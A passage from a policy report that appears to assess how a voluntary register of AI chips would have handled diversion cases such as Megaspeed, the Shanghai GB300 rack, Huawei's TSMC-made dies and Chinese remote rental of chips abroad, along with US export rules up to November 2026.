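If Aivres had taken part, it could have accurately reported the number and model of chips it delivered to Megaspeed in Malaysia. A yearly total for Malaysia would not have looked odd, since the country was building data centers quickly. An entry naming the buyer might have led someone to ask why such a young company needed 136,000 chips. But Nvidia's compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and concluded that it had no Chinese shareholders, according to the Taiwanese news site 自由財經's *供應610億輝達晶片給中企白手套現蹤？*. Register staff, with less information than Nvidia, would probably have accepted that conclusion.

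Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, because some chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia didn't visit.

A register that listed both deliveries and holdings might have exposed this gap, but Megaspeed would have reported its own holdings. A company that had sent chips to China could have reported them all as installed, while an honest company with chips still in a warehouse would have shown a gap and had to explain it.

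The register could still have saved investigators time. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not request Nvidia's sales records until May 2025. If server makers had already been filing quarterly reports, the department could have started with a list of Megaspeed's suppliers.

### Hosting for Chinese customers

Some of the business that made Megaspeed look suspicious may have been legal. Until a new rule restricted the practice in November 2026, US rules allowed companies to rent AI chips to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. Buying chips abroad on behalf of a Chinese company was riskier, because rules from 2023 already limited such shipments. The legality of a deal could therefore depend on who the real buyer was.

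Megaspeed's records show how hard that can be to tell. Some of its largest recorded transactions involve Apex, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems and a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were alike, the deposit was as large as the full price of the hardware, so the customer may have financed the purchase while Megaspeed remained the owner. Both entries record amendments to an agreement to supply computing power from data centers abroad. AsiaOne notes that the records don't name the final users or show any hardware reaching China.

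A compute register would have listed these chips under Megaspeed's name in Southeast Asia. If the company simply hosted them there, the owner and country would both have been correct. Alibaba would still not have appeared in the entries. A field for who paid for the chips would help, but companies would probably be as reluctant to fill it in as they are to name their customers.

The "systems" would also have been easy to miscount. At $3.45 million each, they were more likely racks with 72 chips than servers with eight. If so, the order for 440 systems contained 31,680 chips, but someone who assumed they were servers would have recorded 3,520.

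### A rack in Shanghai

The best physical evidence of diversion is a rack of Nvidia GB300 chips in a Shanghai data center. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the loan documents gave its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack. Exporting such a rack to China without an American license has always been illegal.

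Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. It later traced the serial numbers of servers found in Shanghai to its late 2025 shipments to a customer in Malaysia. It said it did not know how the servers had reached China, according to the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. The data center has ties to Alice Huang. Shanghai Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the equipment.

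If Gigabyte had reported to a register, its entry would have listed an ordinary sale to Malaysia. The later move to China would have appeared only if the Malaysian customer or the Shanghai company had chosen to report it. But if the register had included serial numbers, its staff could have identified the Malaysian buyer as soon as the loan documents came to light, without waiting for Gigabyte to answer questions. The same data center has 32 servers with H200 chips that are harder to trace because their documents give no serial numbers.

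Bloomberg found another possible diversion in customs data. In May 2025 a second company at the site received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, or around 42 units at about $264,000 each. The price and product code pointed to computing servers, but the written description did not fit either. These data do not prove that the shipment contained restricted chips, but they would have justified an inspection. A compute register would probably have had no entry for the shipment, so its staff should compare reports with customs records wherever they can obtain them.

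### Smuggling cases in court

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total, according to Legal 500. In most of the alleged schemes, the first sale would probably have looked normal.

The largest known commercial link to chip diversion is with Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025 came from a front company, which allegedly worked with a Supermicro executive to smuggle AI chips to China. A customer that large would stand out in a list of sales by buyer. But Supermicro's own staff would write that list, and an executive involved in the smuggling could vouch for the customer or leave it out. If Supermicro reported only totals by country, the front company would not appear.

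The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, its case against a US-based smuggling operation, on December 8, 2025, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Tom's Hardware describes what appears to be the same case, in which a network allegedly used false documents to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100s and H200s to China. If the network's members bought the chips in the United States, a register of cross-border sales would not have recorded the purchase, and one that included domestic sales would have shown an American company buying American chips, which would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

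On the day of the announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Some shipments of H200s could therefore be illegal while others were licensed, and register staff would need export license records to tell them apart.

Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China. The route included a Taiwanese server trader that was approved to buy the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If a voluntary register offered participants faster export approval, a trader like this would have a strong reason to join, and could report its purchases accurately while leaving out what it did with the chips afterwards.

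### How many chips smugglers have moved

Published estimates of the number of diverted chips range from tens of thousands to more than a million. In July 2025, US officials thought about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which gives no method for the estimate. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* reports that the Financial Times concluded at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. The newspaper based this on dozens of sales contracts and company filings, and on interviews with people with direct knowledge of the deals.

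Epoch AI's range through the end of 2025 is much higher, at 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026).

The table gives these estimates as shares of world sales. It compares the Financial Times figure with average quarterly sales in 2025, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and the others with the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. The Financial Times chip count is calculated from its price of $489,000 per unit, assuming eight chips per unit. The first two rows count each chip as one H100, which understates the share for faster models.

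| Estimate | Period | Chips or H100-equivalents | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | To July 2025 | 25,000 | About 0.1% |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least 16,000 | About 0.7% |
| Epoch AI, low | To end of 2025 | 290,000 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI, median | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| Epoch AI, high | To end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 8% |

The officials' estimate looks too low. The Financial Times found about two-thirds as many chips in three months as the officials had counted since the controls began. In 2025, people who knew the black market told Bloomberg they doubted any network could smuggle more than 100,000 chips. Epoch's lowest figure is nearly three times that, but its range is very wide, and the true number could lie almost anywhere within it.

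Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says, based on recent court cases, that diversion is below half of one percent. Court cases cover only smuggling that investigators have discovered, so this figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total.

Smuggling hardly changes a register's coverage of world sales, because the chip designers still report each chip when they first sell it. It has a much larger effect on what the register shows about China, the country whose purchases worry American officials most. Chinese companies officially held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's low estimate of smuggled compute brings the total to 1.45 million, so a register that recorded only the official stock would miss 20 percent of the compute in China. It would miss 36 percent under Epoch's median estimate and 58 percent under its high estimate.

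### Identifiers, spot checks and location

Supporters of a register can reply that its operators could check what buyers report. Each chip could carry a unique identifier, inspectors could visit a sample of sites, and the chips could help verify their own location.

Unique identifiers link a found chip to the last company known to have owned it and show when two owners claim the same chip. Investigators could have used them to identify the Malaysian buyer of the Shanghai rack almost at once, but not to discover that the rack was in Shanghai. The identifier has to be on the chip itself, because a server's serial number is of little use if someone has removed the chips.

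**Spot checks** are good at finding large diversions. Suppose a company declares 136,000 chips and 30,000 of them are missing, an invented number in line with the reported gap of "tens of thousands". If inspectors ask to see just ten chips drawn at random, Baker's sampling formula gives the chance that at least one is missing:

1 − (106,000/136,000)^10 = 0.92.

If only one rack of 72 chips is missing, inspectors need to check about 4,300 chips to have a 90 percent chance of noticing. This assumes they can choose which chips to check and verify the chips' identifiers. A tour of rooms the operator selects gives far less assurance.

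A successful inspection also proves only that the chips were there that day. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has faced accusations of using "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia that passed audits before the chips were moved elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials visited a Malaysian site in the Megaspeed case in late 2024 and inspected the company in Singapore the following June. Two years after the first visit, no public account shows where all its chips are.

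**Location verification** can work continuously. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply that only that chip can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the right reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. If no reply comes, the chip may have been diverted or switched off. This method also can't distinguish Singapore from nearby parts of Malaysia or show who is using the chip.

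Network data alone may not show exactly where chips are. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through Nvidia monitoring software that was reachable from outside. Lava could identify the chips' model and network but not the building they were in. Nvidia had by then confirmed that it was working on software to locate its chips but had not released it, according to Tom's Hardware.

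The methods work better together. Inspectors could use a failed location test to decide which site to visit, then use identifiers to check for specific chips there. If the Megaspeed gap was a real diversion, using both methods would probably have exposed it long before November 2026.

### Who could require the checks

A voluntary register could ask participants to accept all of these checks but could not require it. An honest cloud company might agree in return for faster export licenses, but a smuggler would decline, or join and withdraw before the first inspection. A trader who had already sold the chips could not offer access to them, and the new owner would have made no promise to the register.

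The Chip Security Act, which is awaiting passage with the annual defense bill, would make location tracking or inventory monitoring compulsory, supplying some of the authority that voluntary registers lack. If it passes, it will probably do more against diversion than any of them could. But the American government would receive the results and could keep them from other countries, and the act would do little about chips that Huawei designs and sells.

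Chip makers can also require checks through their sales contracts, as Nvidia plans to do with its location software, and refuse to supply buyers that don't comply. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government put it on the Entity List. Other sellers may not have known about Nvidia's decision at the time. If a register had shared refusals, as Wassenaar members do, server makers could have checked their own orders from Megaspeed and its affiliates while the official investigation continued.

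## Compute gained without importing a finished chip

Serial numbers, location checks and shared refusals apply to finished chips. But Huawei obtained millions of chip parts from abroad and assembled AI chips in China, and other Chinese companies rent chips that stay in foreign data centers. A register limited to transfers of finished chips would miss the parts. It would list the rented chips correctly, but only under the country where they are installed.

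### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when American export rules cut Huawei off. But in October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that does a chip's calculations.

The die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The public record does not show how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

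There is no official count of the dies either. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him there were more than 2 million. A month later Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million. Neither figure comes from published production records.

Huawei's later chip, the 910C, combines two dies and has about three-quarters of an H100's rated speed. Allen's industry sources told him that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. The table applies these figures to both estimates.

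| Dies | 910Cs started | 910Cs that work | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 | About 570,000 |
| 3 million | 1.5 million | 1.125 million | About 860,000 |

The dies from TSMC were enough for about 1.1 to 1.6 years of Huawei's sales at the estimated 2025 level of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei used some of the dies singly in the 910B, which gives roughly the same compute per die.

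### Stocks of high-bandwidth memory

Dies are of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The United States began to control exports of this memory on December 2, 2024, but companies had until December 31 to comply for certain items, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Chinese buyers had expected the controls, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and others were stockpiling memory from Samsung.

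SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks before the memory controls began. A 910C needs eight, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Using all the TSMC dies would take 8 to 12 million stacks, leaving 1 to 5 million for dies from SMIC, China's largest foundry. On this estimate, the stockpile let Huawei turn the TSMC dies into AI chips after the controls began and make some chips from domestic dies as well.

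SemiAnalysis also described a way around the controls, in which suppliers shipped the memory attached to a cheap processor and buyers in China then detached the memory. A chip register would either exclude such a product because its processor was too weak or list it as a slow chip, and would not record the memory, the valuable part, in either case.

### Where reporting would have to begin

Huawei's chips were not finished until they were packaged in China. The first company expected to report them would have been Huawei or its packaging company, and neither would probably have reported to a voluntary register. The arms register has the same gap for weapons produced under licence. To record this compute, a register would have needed TSMC to report the dies when it shipped them and Samsung to report the memory when it sold it.

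TSMC's report would have named Sophgo as the customer, so it would not have exposed Huawei by itself. Register staff would have had to compare the dies a designer received with the finished chips it declared:

unexplained dies = dies received − dies in stock − (working chips × dies per chip ÷ packaging yield)

Suppose a designer receives 2 million dies, has 200,000 in stock and declares 90,000 working single-die chips at a 90 percent yield. The chips account for 100,000 dies, which leaves 1.7 million unexplained. A designer with something to hide would probably not report at all, but staff would then see 2 million dies with no declared product and have good reason to ask the foundry about its customer.

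To make this check, a register would need a way to pick out the dies that could end up in AI chips. Foundries also make advanced dies for phones, cars and ordinary servers, and a register that covered them all would collect a vast amount of irrelevant data.

Under American export controls, foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this presumption in January 2025 through *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Companies could rebut it by relying on a designer that BIS had approved or that met its criteria for an "authorized" designer. In some cases, the foundry or an approved packaging company could instead attest to the finished chip's characteristics.

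In November 2026, BIS removed two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers that have a location or parent company in China, several other groups of countries, or the five countries that now need chip licenses (National Law Review, 2026). Such a designer now generally has to be approved or authorized itself. A foundry also needs a license to ship a restricted chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

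Under these rules, TSMC could not have shipped the dies on Sophgo's word that they were harmless. The rules also affect designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The new rules can't recover the dies Huawei already has, and SMIC is unlikely to apply the rules to its Chinese customers.

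### Training on rented chips

A developer can use chips in another country remotely, without importing parts or smuggling anything. For example, a Malaysian data center could lawfully import 4,000 AI chips and declare them to a register. A Chinese developer could then rent them, upload its code and training data, run the training from Beijing and download the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would take about 27 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second.

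For any chips that Megaspeed only hosted for Alibaba's subsidiary, the register's entry would be correct but would not show that a Chinese company was their only user.

Until November 2026, renting chips also appeared not to require the license needed to buy them. BIS had confirmed in May that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a license to obtain advanced chips even outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

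Chinese companies may rent about 1 million H100-equivalents of compute abroad. This is ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, which includes rentals, minus Epoch's figures for China's official stock (1.16 million) and smuggled chips (660,000). The estimate is very uncertain, partly because the two sources use different methods. If it is roughly right, Chinese companies rent almost as much compute abroad as they officially own.

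### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides, or will provide, large amounts of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure that EU export controls also use.

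The news site TechCrunch put this limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a limit of 12,000,000 lets a data center rent out up to 757 of them to these companies without a license. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit.

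This is a low threshold. If each H100 needs 1.25 kW, 758 of them need just under 1 MW, about twice the EU's reporting threshold for data centers. The 2024 American reporting proposal had a threshold of about 100,000 H100s. A developer with 757 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the proposal's threshold for a training run.

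An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and run a separate job at each. The developer would have 7,000 chips in total, and probably no operator would need a license. If the developer trained one model across all ten sites, the sites might well count as linked.

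A chip supplier has to obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including checks on whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The rule also covers a customer outside China that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

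Under the rule, an operator that starts renting already installed chips to Chinese companies above the limit needs a license, even though no hardware moves. Data centers that were already doing so before the rule was published have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

The rule still leaves two ways to rent chips without a license. Compute used exclusively to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. A customer could claim this use and train a generative model instead, and register staff could not detect this from a chip count. The rule's text also does not cover data centers inside the United States, according to National Law Review's analysis, although most of the world's compute is there.

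### Doubts about the rule's authority

BIS's power to regulate rented compute is open to question, partly because BIS used to say that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It gave this advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

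BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

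BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Its legal argument rests on its authority over transfers of chips within a foreign country. Under the rule, a change from a permitted to a forbidden use counts as such a transfer. This is a stronger basis than a direct claim to regulate cloud services, but it stretches the word "transfer" to cover a chip that doesn't move.

BIS goes further on deals made before November 2026. It says that a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters always covered data centers where such a company used more than half of the compute, and it asks violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. They are hard to reconcile with BIS's May 2025 guidance, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes. In that guidance,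 BIS treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. That would have been an odd way to describe the training if it was already forbidden without a license.

The 90-day deadline also has problems. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the new licenses would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not specify which existing arrangements qualify.

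BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a case (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule could change quickly because its authority is disputed and support for it inside the government is divided, so a compute register should not depend on it for data.

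### Reporting holdings or reporting users

The organizers of a compute register could respond to remote access by asking operators what chips they hold or who uses them. Reports of holdings would also include chips that designers keep in-house and any Huawei chips in participating companies' data centers.

| | Holdings | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company reports | Chips by model and site | Large customers, their parent companies and the compute they use |
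| Customer must provide | Nothing, unless it owns chips in a rented building | Proof of ownership, and the names of clients it trains models for |
| Shows | Where compute is | Who benefits from it |
| Misses | Remote use | Unrented chips and hidden owners |
| Possible check | Count the chips | Compare contracts, payments and usage records |

Reports of chip holdings are much easier to obtain because a cloud company already knows how many chips it owns, inspectors can count them, and the reports reveal nothing about individual customers.

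User reports need information that many cloud companies do not have. To get it, they would have to trace a customer's ownership through holding companies and ask customers that resell compute to name their clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to this information. Customers would have to accept new terms, and some would worry that a competitor or foreign government might learn how much compute they buy.

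These checks have some precedent. The January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires recipients to screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones. The monthly reports that suppliers now file for exempt shipments to the five countries include more detail than most register proposals call for. They list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. But they record deliveries, so they would not show a customer that rented the chips six months later.

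A register could collect less information by leaving out customers' names. Each cloud company would report its chips by site and how much compute it had rented to customers from each country, counting each customer under the country of its ultimate parent company. A company with 10,000 chips at a data center in Malaysia might report 3,000 in use by Chinese companies, 1,000 by American ones and 6,000 by others. This would show the scale of remote access, though a country's only large customer would be easy to identify.

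The figures should include peak use as well as total use. A customer that rents 3,000 chips for a year and one that rents 12,000 for three months both use about 26 million chip-hours. But the second customer can run a training job on four times as many chips at once, which a yearly average would hide.

China would probably oppose reporting even totals by country. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised measures in response, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A cloud company that volunteered user data might also lose Chinese customers to companies that did not.

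While it is in force, the November rule reduces that disadvantage, because a data center operator that won't identify its customers may be unable to buy more American chips. Cloud companies that have to collect this information for their suppliers could send a register the totals by country at little extra cost. A voluntary register should therefore ask for holdings first, and add users' totals by country where operators already make these checks.
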